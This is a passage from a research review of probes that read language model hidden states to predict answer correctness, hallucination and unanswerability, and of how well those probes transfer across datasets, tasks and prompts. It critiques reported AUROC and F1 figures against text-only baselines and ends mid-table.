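In an appendix, Lugoloobi and colleagues report a transfer matrix for MATH, GSM8K and AIME, a set of problems from a harder competition. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on all three, using the state at the end of the prompt. The table shows the AUROCs for MATH and GSM8K and the retained margins calculated from them.

| Model | MATH → GSM8K | Native GSM8K | Margin kept | GSM8K → MATH | Native MATH | Margin kept |
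|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.727 | 0.762 | 87% | 0.796 | 0.844 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.730 | 0.758 | 89% | 0.760 | 0.841 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.720 | 0.767 | 82% | 0.794 | 0.846 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.515 | 0.640 | 11% | 0.589 | 0.739 | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.710 | 0.761 | 80% | 0.662 | 0.845 | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.725 | 0.629 | 174% | 0.540 | 0.850 | 11% |
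| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.692 | 0.686 | 103% | 0.656 | 0.860 | 43% |

In the three Qwen models that don't reason at length, probes kept 76% to 89% of their margin in both directions. This is the best evidence so far of a pre-generation signal that works across mathematics problems of different difficulty. The researchers didn't run a text-only baseline on the same transfers, but in all five settings where they report a native baseline, the probe trained on MATH did better on GSM8K than a word-frequency classifier trained on GSM8K itself. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 0.720 and 0.568.

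Among the reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B's probes transferred well in only one direction. Probes trained on MATH did about as well on GSM8K as probes trained on GSM8K itself, and much better at medium effort, though the 174% there reflects a poor GSM8K probe more than excellent transfer. Probes trained on GSM8K kept less than half of their margin on MATH. GPT-OSS-20B solves 90% to 94% of GSM8K, so a probe trained on it has few failures to learn from, and those may be odd cases such as ambiguously worded problems. MATH offers a wider range of difficulty. Transfer was poor both ways in the DeepSeek model, which learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model.

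The AIME results deserve almost no weight, because the test set has only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves about 7% of them. Its probe trained on MATH scored 0.931 on AIME, which is the score it would get if the model had solved only one problem and the probe had ranked that problem above 27 of the other 29. The probe trained on GSM8K scored 1.000, probably by ranking that one problem first.

Small differences elsewhere in the matrix are also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, the paper reports a native AUROC of 0.717 in one appendix table and 0.758 in another.

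### Code

Code is a convenient test case because unit tests determine whether an answer is right. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. For the three weakest models, which solved 14% to 30% of the tasks, the probes scored 0.81 to 0.91. Word-frequency classifiers scored 0.83 to 0.86, so most of the signal was already in the task's text. GPT-OSS-20B solved over three quarters of the tasks, and its probes scored only 0.67 to 0.71.

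Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, studied one model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. He trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first program would pass, which it did on 40% of tasks. He tested the probe on 50 random splits of the tasks, choosing the layer using only the training tasks in each split. The probe's average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier based only on prompt length.

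Di Cicco also removed the linear effect of length from the states. For each of the 2,560 coordinates, he fitted a straight line that predicts its value from the number of prompt tokens, then subtracted the prediction. The probe still scored 0.842 on what was left, so it doesn't only measure length. It could still rely on other features of the text, such as wording that may reveal whether LiveCodeBench classes a task as easy, medium or hard. Di Cicco didn't test a word-frequency baseline. Such baselines scored high in the other study, which suggests that the probe's lead over prompt length overstates what the model's states add.

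Di Cicco's probe may also partly predict the length of the solution. He cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so any program the model couldn't finish within that limit failed, regardless of its quality. Neither study of code tests transfer. Di Cicco used one model and one benchmark, and Lugoloobi and colleagues worked on both mathematics and code but say they did not test transfer between them.

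### Does longer reasoning weaken the signal?

The AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, which Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret as evidence that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt-final state. These figures are averages over datasets, and the scores for individual datasets show a different pattern.

| Dataset | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
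|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The headline figures match the averages of the MATH, GSM8K and AIME scores. About four fifths of the fall in AUROC comes from AIME. At high effort the model solves about 96% of AIME problems, and the reported AUROCs are consistent with a test set containing just two failures. On MATH, by far the largest set, the AUROC didn't fall.

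The same problem affects the claim that more flexible probes recover the lost signal. A small neural network averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, but its advantage came entirely from AIME, where it scored 0.858 against the linear probe's 0.375. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

The AMC result is more reliable because it comes from nearly 3,000 test problems. It may still reflect a shortage of training data rather than a change in the signal, since the AMC probes were trained on only 640 problems. If the training set resembled the test set, the model failed about 250 of those problems at low effort and about 100 at high effort. The word-frequency classifier's score also fell on AMC, from 0.692 to 0.625, which suggests that the remaining failures are harder to predict.

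When a model samples its answers, even a perfect probe can't fully predict which ones will be correct. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, and the probe knows which half each problem belongs to. The easier half accounts for 60% of successes (0.45/0.75) and 20% of failures (0.05/0.25). The probe ranks a random success above a random failure with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and ties with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. Nothing in the prompt-final state could raise this, because the remaining variation comes from sampling after the answer begins. Longer reasoning adds more sampling steps that can change the outcome, although a majority vote averages out some of this randomness.

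Training a model to reason may affect probe scores more than the length of its reasoning does. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared native probes on versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different post-training. On MATH, the probes scored 0.838 for the ordinary chat version and 0.739 for the reasoning version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, they scored 0.777 and 0.640. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained at low effort still works at high effort.

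### Reading the state during the reasoning

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested how much a probe's accuracy improves when it reads the model's internal states later in generation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to reason step by step on three mathematics datasets and trained small neural networks as probes on the models' states. They balanced each dataset so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. At the last prompt token, the probes reached 60% to 76%, compared with 54% to 69% for BERT, an older language model they trained to classify the question text.

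Waiting for the reasoning did not improve the probe's accuracy for Llama on olympiad problems, where it was 76.4% before the first output token and 75.9% after the last. It did help on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 69.4%. On olympiad problems, the early signal may partly be a forecast of answer length, as in Di Cicco's study. Llama's answers there averaged 402 tokens with a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many of them. Afzal and colleagues found that layers 14 and 16 were among the five best for Llama on all three datasets, but they don't report testing a probe trained on one dataset on another.

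The clearest successful transfer between easy and hard mathematics comes from probes that read the model's internal state during generation. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate, at every token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The model stops and abstains once the estimate falls below a threshold. Their experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, with problems from GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench. They measured selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the problems the model doesn't abandon.

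On OlympiadBench, a probe trained on GSM8K performed nearly as well as one trained on OlympiadBench itself at every abstention rate. The gap was slightly larger when transferring from OlympiadBench to GSM8K. In both directions, the transferred probe beat all the baselines, including prompt-only probes trained on the target dataset.

This result is little evidence about whether pre-generation predictors transfer, because Davidov and colleagues didn't transfer the prompt-only probes. The scores without transfer suggest that much of the useful information appears only during generation. Phi-3 solved 16% of OlympiadBench. Abstaining on 90% of the problems raised its accuracy on the rest to 34% with the best prompt-only method and to 64% with the probe that used every token. Probes on states from the middle of a solution may also transfer more easily, since a model's mistakes could affect those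 states similarly on easy and hard problems, but the study doesn't test this.

Transfer during reasoning is weaker between arithmetic and other tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used 25 tasks that included arithmetic, logic, timelines and wordplay. They copied single hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model was asked to answer the same question immediately, and labeled each state by whether copying it led to the correct answer. Probes for this label scored above chance on 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks.

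In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC between two non-arithmetic types of reasoning was 0.62 to 0.75, but only 0.55 to 0.63 when one of the two was arithmetic. These figures concern how useful a state partway through the reasoning is, rather than whether the model will succeed, so they bear on pre-generation prediction only by analogy. They are consistent with the trivia direction's failure on GSM8K, where a signal learned on other tasks also lost most of its strength on multi-step calculation.

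### Pairs still untested

Using the prompt-final state, these studies test transfer among trivia, narrow factual sets, arithmetic and GSM8K, and among MATH, GSM8K and AIME. None of them tests whether a frozen probe transfers between mathematics and code, in either direction, or from one programming benchmark to another. They also include no set of science problems that require reasoning rather than recall.

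Testing transfer from mathematics to code would take little new work, because Lugoloobi and colleagues have already run GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model on both kinds of task. They would have to label both the same way, since their mathematics label is a majority vote of five answers and their code label counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes. They would also need to test a text-only baseline on the same transfer, because word-frequency classifiers performed almost as well as the probes on LiveCodeBench.

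## Do hallucination predictors carry over to other tasks and prompt settings?

Researchers use "hallucination" for several kinds of failure, and a probe trained to detect one may not detect another. Tests on trivia and mathematics mostly avoid this problem because an answer either matches the reference or doesn't. In summarization and translation, what counts as a hallucination depends on the task. Most of the studies below read the model's states only after it has written its response. The one study that tested transfer using the state at the end of the prompt found that its probes worked fairly well on new datasets for the same task but poorly on a different task.

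### Three failures with one name

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, distinguish wrong answers that a model gives because it lacks the knowledge from those it gives despite having it. They asked a model each question six times, once taking its most likely answer and five times with random sampling. If all six answers were wrong, they concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. If all six were right, they asked again with a different prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

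A third failure is text that a supplied source doesn't support. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) give the example of an article that mentions a Nubian goat without saying where the breed comes from. If a summary calls it a British breed, that is a hallucination by their definition, even though it is true. At every layer they tested, they found hallucinations that contradict the source harder to detect than ones that only add to it.

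These failures depend on different things, so a probe may need different information to predict each one. A lack of knowledge depends on the question and the model's training, and the prompt-final state can reflect it, for instance through the subject's familiarity. An error despite knowledge occurs on a question that the model usually gets right, so if the trivia-trained direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tracks familiarity, it would probably predict a correct answer. Unsupported text depends on how the response relates to the source. A model may write two faithful sentences and then an unsupported one because of a token it happened to sample, in which case the prompt-final state can give only a rough estimate of the risk.

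Simhi and colleagues found some evidence that the first two failures differ inside the model. They took the difference between a model's average states after correct and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations while it answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only 5% to 7% of the errors it made because it didn't know the answer.

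They also measured the probability a model gave to the first token of its answer, which depends only on the top-layer state at the last prompt token, and chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. When Mistral 7B answered wrongly despite knowing the answer, this probability was still above the threshold in 18% of cases on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. A pre-generation predictor that relied on this probability would miss those errors. A trained probe might do better, since it can use information in the state that the next-token probabilities leave out.

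### Forecasts from the last token of the query

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B on 15 kinds of text generation, including question answering, translation, dialogue and number conversion, using data from over 700 datasets. They then trained a small neural network on the model's internal state at the last token of each query to predict whether the response would be a hallucination.

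Ji and colleagues labeled the responses using three automatic measures, with no human checks. The measures were whether a separate model judged that the response followed from the source or reference text, how many words the response shared with the reference, and a score from a system that checks faithfulness by asking questions about the text. A response counted as faithful if it passed the first check and scored above the median on the other two, and as a hallucination if it failed the first and scored below the median on both of the others. Responses with mixed results fit neither definition, and leaving them out would make forecasting easier because the remaining responses are clearly good or clearly bad.

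The label "hallucination" covers several of the failures above. In question answering, one hallucination was the answer "ligaments" where the reference had "cartilage". In translation, another rendered the Chinese word for sparrow as the name Maggie, which is simply a bad translation. There is little reason to expect a probe that learns to predict bad translations to also detect gaps in knowledge of anatomy.

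When Ji and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task, accuracy averaged 84.3%, with 74.2% on dialogue, 76.9% on translation, 82.6% on question answering and 96.0% on number conversion. They then tested transfer for two of the tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | New question-answering datasets | 73.3% |
| Question answering | Translation | 65.1% |
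| Translation | New translation datasets | 73.8% |
| Translation | Question answering | 37.5% |

The question-answering probe also reached 78.8% on ANAH, a separate collection of model answers with annotated hallucinations. Ji and colleagues conclude that the useful features are shared within a task but not across tasks.

The translation probe's 37.5% accuracy is worse than a coin flip, and reversing all its predictions would have raised it to 62.5%. The cause could be a badly placed threshold or a signal that indicates hallucination on one task and its absence on the other. The 65.1% accuracy in the other direction is also hard to interpret, because Ji and colleagues don't give the share of hallucinations in each test set. If most of the translations had the same label, always guessing that label might do as well.

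The success on new datasets may partly come from cues that have little to do with the model's knowledge. The translation tasks cover 394 datasets in many language pairs, and Llama 2 probably handles some pairs much worse than others. A probe that recognized the language pair could do well on a new dataset without detecting anything about individual sentences. A classifier trained on the text of the queries would test this, but Ji and colleagues used weaker baselines. They asked the model whether it could answer, and they set a threshold on the probability the model assigned to the query's words.

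Another of their results suggests that the probe mainly detects queries that are hard for models of this size. When they used Mistral 7B's states to predict Llama 2's hallucinations, accuracy on four tasks fell by only 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points, even though Mistral's states can't reflect what Llama 2 in particular is about to write.

### The same questions under different instructions

Simhi and colleagues tested a much smaller change. To produce errors despite knowledge, they put different kinds of text before the question:

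- instructions to be accurate
- a persona, such as a hesitant person asking for help
- a story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test
- ordinary requests like those people send to chatbots

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. When a model had answered a question correctly in all six attempts, these prompts led to errors in 4% to 6% of cases on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions.

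Which questions a model got wrong depended heavily on the prompt. Of the questions it got wrong under at least one of two kinds of prompt, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both. But a linear probe trained to separate errors from correct answers under one kind of prompt worked almost as well under the others. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the transferred probes came within 5% of probes trained on the kind of prompt they were tested on. Simhi and colleagues infer that the errors share an underlying mechanism across prompts.

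These post-answer probes read layer 15 at the final token of the answer. By then the model has already written "Arctic fox", and its hidden state can reflect how well that answer fits the question. A probe at the last prompt token would have to predict the switch from polar bear to Arctic fox before either appeared. It would also have to work across four kinds of preceding text, which might shift the state at the end of the prompt more than the state after a short answer.

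The transfer is also easier than a move to a new dataset. The questions come from the same collection, the answers are equally short, and the label means the same thing. Because the model makes many of the same errors under each prompt, some questions may occur in both the training and test data unless the researchers kept them apart. The result therefore shows that a post-answer probe can still work when the instructions change, which matters to anyone who edits a chatbot's system prompt, but not that it would work on questions about a different subject or on a summary.

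### Text that a source doesn't support

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 13B do three tasks from supplied material: summarize news articles, reply in a conversation using a given fact, and describe a restaurant from a list of its attributes. Annotators marked every unsupported span in the responses. The probes combined states from all the response tokens, so they are also post-answer probes.

The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinations that the probe flags). F1 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because always flagging a response scores 2p/(1 + p) when a share p of the responses contain hallucinations. That baseline is 0.70 for the restaurant task, where 54% of responses contain hallucinations. CH-Wang and colleagues used a similar baseline, flagging responses at random with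 whatever probability scores best. Each probe in the table had the same amount of training data.

| Tested on | Coin | Trained on summaries | Trained on dialogue | Trained on restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.70 (native) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.93 (native) | 0.81 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.86 (native) |

On summaries, the transferred probes kept 81% to 89% of the native probe's margin over a coin flip. They kept 14% to 36% on dialogue and none on restaurants. CH-Wang and colleagues describe these results as a lack of generalization, which is true of only dialogue and restaurants. Training on both of the other tasks together improved on the better single task by at most 0.01.

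The 0.06 means the probe trained on summaries flagged hardly any of the hallucinations in the restaurant descriptions. The probe may have learned to flag few responses because only 28% of the model's summaries contained a hallucination.

Changing how the errors arose could lower a probe's performance as much as changing the task. A probe trained on Llama's own summaries scored 0.17 on a test set made by having people insert errors into reference summaries. Half of the summaries in that set contained errors, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.67.

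*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested newer detectors on RAGTruth, a set of model responses that people had annotated for unsupported text. The responses answer questions from passages, summarize news, or describe a business from structured data. One detector, ReDeEP, scores the tokens of a finished response by how much the model attends to the source and how much its later processing draws on stored knowledge. ReDeEP has no trained direction, but its settings need tuning on labeled data.

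With settings tuned on RAGTruth, ReDeEP scored at chance on Dolly, another set of responses based on supplied text (AUROC 0.50). Its result on Dolly was weak even with settings tuned on Dolly itself (0.62). Settings tuned on Dolly transferred better to RAGTruth, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.75 for settings tuned on RAGTruth. ReDeEP therefore kept 88% of its margin over chance in that direction.

Linear probes also failed when the dataset changed. A logistic regression probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, which also asks questions about passages. Dubanowska and colleagues say the probe read "the last token", apparently of the finished response. The labeling method also changed, since people annotated RAGTruth while a language model judged the SQuAD answers against references.

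Dubanowska and colleagues trace much of the detectors' good performance on RAGTruth to a shortcut based on task type. Llama 2 7B produced unsupported text in 86% of its business descriptions, but only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged all business descriptions and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP. A linear probe on Llama's activations could identify the business-description prompts perfectly, so a hallucination probe could easily learn the same rule. The rule can't separate supported from unsupported responses on a dataset with only one kind of task.

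### Reading another model's finished text

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) got the strongest transfer to new datasets. They had a separate "observer" model read the source, the question and a finished response without generating any text. Their probe is a logistic regression on the observer's middle-layer states, averaged over the response tokens and compressed to 512 numbers. They trained it on 15,090 RAGTruth responses by six different models, using four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

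One probe per observer worked on all six models' responses. Leaving one model's responses out of training and testing on them, using prompts that were also new to the probe, changed the average AUROC by only 0.003. CH-Wang and colleagues had found something similar within one family: the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 detected the 13B version's hallucinations about as well as the 13B version detected its own.

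Changing the dataset mattered much more. Probes trained on RAGTruth but not on HaluEval, a second hallucination benchmark, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores. But it does contain summaries, and the probes scored 0.77 to 0.84 on those, so having the same task in both datasets did not prevent a drop in scores.

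The question-answering result seems to conflict with Dubanowska and colleagues' finding that transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD was near chance. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over the whole response instead of reading a single token, and averaging scored at least 0.07 higher in all their comparisons. They also limited how closely the probe could fit its training data. Either choice might help transfer, or HaluEval's questions might be easier than SQuAD's. Rathmayr and colleagues found that response length explains little of the probe's ranking on RAGTruth, but that check doesn't cover HaluEval.

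They also tested whether probes trained to detect wrong answers can detect unsupported text. They trained these probes on question-answering data without source text, labeled by how closely each answer matched the reference, and tested them on RAGTruth. The probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, while probes of the same size trained on RAGTruth's own labels scored 0.79 to 0.85. The correctness probes kept 40% to 72% of the RAGTruth-trained probes' margin over chance, though the two sets of probes also differed in layer and numerical precision.

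Even that may overstate how much wrong answers and unsupported text have in common. RAGTruth's test set has three equally large tasks, whose rates of unsupported responses range from 17.8% to 64.3%, with an overall rate of 34.9%. Given these rates, a classifier that knew only the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.73. The correctness probes did no better, so they may have been telling the tasks apart instead of detecting unsupported text. Probes trained on RAGTruth's labels did detect unsupported text, since they scored 0.77 to 0.88 within single tasks.

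### Results by position

| Study | Position read | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Last query token, before the response | Datasets within one task | 73–74% accuracy |
| Ji and colleagues | Last query token, before the response | Question answering to translation, and the reverse | 65.1% and 37.5% accuracy |
| Simhi and colleagues | Last answer token | Text before the question | Within 5% of native |
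| CH-Wang and colleagues | All response tokens | Task | F1 near native on summaries; 0.02–0.05 above the coin on dialogue; at or far below it on restaurants |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, ReDeEP | Response tokens | RAGTruth to Dolly | AUROC 0.50 (native 0.62) |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | Last token, apparently of the response | RAGTruth to SQuAD | AUROC 0.51 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Average of response tokens, in an observer model | RAGTruth to HaluEval | AUROC 0.84–0.94 on questions, 0.68–0.80 on dialogue, 0.64–0.70 on summaries |

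The evidence on probes that use only prompt-final states is the two rows from Ji and colleagues. Their probe transferred to new datasets within question answering and within translation, with some loss of accuracy. It did not transfer from translation to question answering, and in the opposite direction it may do no better than always guessing the most common label. These results cover one model released in 2023, rely on automatic labels, and do not include AUROCs.

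Rathmayr and colleagues also tried the last token before the response, where their probes scored about 0.52 on RAGTruth itself. This test can't show whether the prompt-final state contains information about unsupported text, because they took the state from the observer model. That state is identical for all six models' responses to the same prompt, so no probe could tell those responses apart. The score is also well below the 0.73 that a predictor could get from the task type alone, assuming similar hallucination rates in the training data. The probes evidently failed to use even the task type, which Dubanowska and colleagues could read perfectly from Llama's activations. A fair test would use the prompt-final states of the models that wrote the responses, which is possible for the four of the six whose weights are public.

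## Do different kinds of unanswerable question share one signal?

A question may be unanswerable because a math problem omits a quantity, a passage doesn't contain the requested fact, or nobody knows the answer. A probe trained on one dataset usually works on another whose questions lack answers for the same reason. Its success on questions that lack answers for a different reason depends on the model, the layer and the way of measuring. Kamiński and colleagues, who ran the broadest test, consider it unresolved whether probes transfer between reasons. Their probes also failed when the user supplied the information piece by piece over a conversation.

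### What the label can forecast

A probe for unanswerability indicates when a model should abstain, but the model may still answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models math problems that have no valid answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems in SUM, a synthetic set, and on 31% to 82% of those in UMWP, a set of easier word problems.

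The models often answer unanswerable questions even when their states distinguish these well from answerable ones. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied prompts that break a formal rule, such as cot(−540°), which is undefined, or Python code that calls a text function on a number. Across 11 models, a single direction at the last prompt token separated possible from impossible prompts with an average AUROC of 0.939. For four of the models, they also classified the responses with help from a language model. These models answered 20 to 34 of the about 50 impossible prompts in each domain as if nothing were wrong.

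The answerability label is still useful for studying transfer because it stays the same for every model, whereas the correctness label for a question can change with the model's ability. Researchers can also compare answerability across tasks as different as arithmetic and reading.

### Transfer between passage datasets

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, reported the earliest of these cross-dataset results. They used three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters and three datasets that pair questions with passages: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on 800 questions, half of them unanswerable. With an ordinary prompt, the probes reached an F1 of 0.76 to 0.90 on the dataset they were trained on. They scored lower on the other datasets, but still well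 above a baseline that used the model's first layer. Slobodkin and colleagues concluded that the probes had found an abstract signal of unanswerability.

The first-layer baseline is very easy to beat. It scored 0.15 to 0.48 with the ordinary prompt. Given the share of unanswerable questions in each test set, labeling every question unanswerable would have scored 0.67 on SQuAD 2.0, 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.57 on MuSiQue. A transferred probe could therefore beat the baseline and still do worse than a constant guess.

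The token position at which a probe reads the hidden state also matters. Slobodkin and colleagues describe reading the last layer at the first generated token, although their conclusion refers to states before the model decodes the answer. If the state includes the first output token as input, and that token begins the word "unanswerable", the probe can easily detect the answer from that token. Their result is therefore close to pre-generation prediction but may not qualify as it.

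In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) read the activations of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B before the response, at the template tokens that follow the user's message. They used four passage datasets. At each layer and template position, they computed the difference between the mean activations for unanswerable and answerable questions. They then added each of these candidate directions to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable".

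On new datasets, the direction's recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a logistic regression. Recall depends on the cutoff, which may explain part of that difference. When Lavi and colleagues reset the direction's cutoff using labeled examples from the target dataset, it performed on average within 2.6% of directions derived from that dataset. They didn't adjust the logistic regression in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show that it ranked the questions worse. The logistic regression also beat the unadjusted direction on MuSiQue by 8 to 12 points of F1.

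How a question is made unanswerable also affects the probe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained two sets of probes on the last prompt token. For one set, the unanswerable questions came with their original, unhelpful passages, and for the other, the same questions had the passage deleted. They tested both sets on new SQuAD questions that all came with passages. The probes trained with the original passages reached an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.923 and 0.904 for those trained with the passages deleted.

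The probes trained on blanks kept 93% to 95% of the margin, which suggests that missing and irrelevant passages produce much the same signal. The transfer wasn't quite frozen, because Zhang and colleagues calibrated each of six probes on labeled questions with passages before averaging them. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, a classifier that used only the lengths of the question and passage also improved when it trained on the original passages, so part of what a probe learns there may be a shortcut in the text.

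### Three reasons, six datasets

Kamiński and colleagues varied the reason questions were unanswerable as well as the dataset. They took about 600 questions, half of them answerable, from each of six datasets, with two datasets for each reason.

| Why there is no answer | Datasets | How the unanswerable questions arise |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits information | SUM, UMWP | Math problems with something missing or wrong; SUM pairs each with a minimally different answerable version |
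| The passage omits information | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | People wrote plausible questions that the passage doesn't answer (SQuAD 2.0); a similar paragraph replaces one that is needed (MuSiQue) |
| Nobody knows | SelfAware, KUQ | Questions about the future, unsolved problems or matters of opinion, often called known unknowns |

These categories are loose. According to Liu and colleagues, some SUM problems had key information deleted, but others were given ambiguous information, unrealistic conditions or unrelated objects, or had the question itself removed. A problem with an unrealistic condition is more like Du and Hu's impossible prompts than like a problem with a missing number.

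The study covers six open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families, with about 8 to 31 billion parameters. For each dataset, Kamiński's group trained a logistic regression on the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, then tested it on the other datasets without retraining.

They also wrote down how they would interpret the results before running each main analysis. They committed the rule for the first transfer test to their code repository 12 minutes before the first result. This protects only weakly against choosing an interpretation afterward, because no outside party held the record and the code was often ready to run when they committed a rule. They disclose that they amended one later rule before running its test.

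Probes tested on the dataset they were trained on averaged 0.94 to 0.98. Probes trained on one math set scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, in both directions and in all six models. Probes transferred between the two passage sets scored 0.77 to 0.90. Compared with a typical same-dataset score of 0.95, a transferred score of 0.77 keeps 60% of the margin over chance (0.5), and 0.90 keeps 89%. Probes for known unknowns did much worse on mathematics: the SelfAware probe scored about 0.995 on its own dataset and 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM.

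Transfer between mathematics and passages was less consistent. When the researchers chose one layer per model using their four initial datasets (SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware), probes scored 0.66 to 0.94. After they added MuSiQue and KUQ and chose the layer again, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 between the math datasets and SQuAD, and from 0.17 to 0.90 between the math datasets and MuSiQue. A score of 0.17 is far below chance, so in that case the direction carried information about answerability, but with the opposite sign.

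The researchers concluded against a shared signal for four of the six models, or for all six, depending on how they chose the layer. They based this conclusion on an average over the 12 possible transfers among the first four datasets. Only two of the 12 are between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, and six involve SelfAware. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether SelfAware is a fair test of known unknowns.

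### A word classifier that transfers

SelfAware turned out to be a poor test, because a classifier that ignores the model can solve it. Kamiński and colleagues represented each question by its TF-IDF weights. In the standard version, a word that occurs k times in a question, and appears in n of the N questions in the dataset, gets the weight

k × log(N/n)

In a set of 600 questions, a word found in 300 of them gets a weight of 0.69 per occurrence, and a word found in six gets 4.6. The weights ignore word order, so a logistic regression trained on them can learn only which words go with which label.

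This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. It kept about 90% of its margin over chance when transferred between them, because quiz questions and unanswerable ones differ in style in the same way in both sets. KUQ was meant to check the SelfAware result, but it shares this flaw, so agreement between the two adds little evidence.

Vocabulary is much better controlled in the math and passage sets. The word classifier scored only 0.48 on MuSiQue, and it trailed the native probes by 0.44 to 0.72 across all four sets. It scored 0.24 on SUM, probably because each problem has a near-identical twin with the opposite label. If the twin is in the training data, the classifier copies its label and gets the problem wrong. A word classifier that can't learn the label on its own dataset can't transfer to another one, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the transfer between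 the two math sets.

Length could still contribute, because deleting a quantity makes a problem shorter, and Kamiński and colleagues report no length-only baseline for these sets. Du and Hu tested their own method on a version of GSM8K in which length did not predict answerability, and it still scored 0.799.

### Removing what the words predict

Since they had no dataset of known unknowns with matched wording, the researchers tried to subtract the wording from the states. They fitted a linear map from the TF-IDF weights t to the prompt-final state h, using only the training questions, and kept what the map could not predict:

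r = h − (At + c)

Here A is a matrix and c is a constant vector. They then trained and tested probes on r. Di Cicco used the same approach to remove prompt length in his study of code. The procedure is called lexical residualization when it uses word weights.

Probes on the remaining part of the states still detected known unknowns, scoring 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware. On the questions that the word classifier got wrong, the reported separation was 0.98 to 0.99. The states therefore contain information beyond the vocabulary. But in three of the six models, the failure to transfer to mathematics disappeared.

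| Model | SelfAware → SUM | Same, wording removed | KUQ → SUM, layer from six datasets | KUQ → SUM, layer from four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
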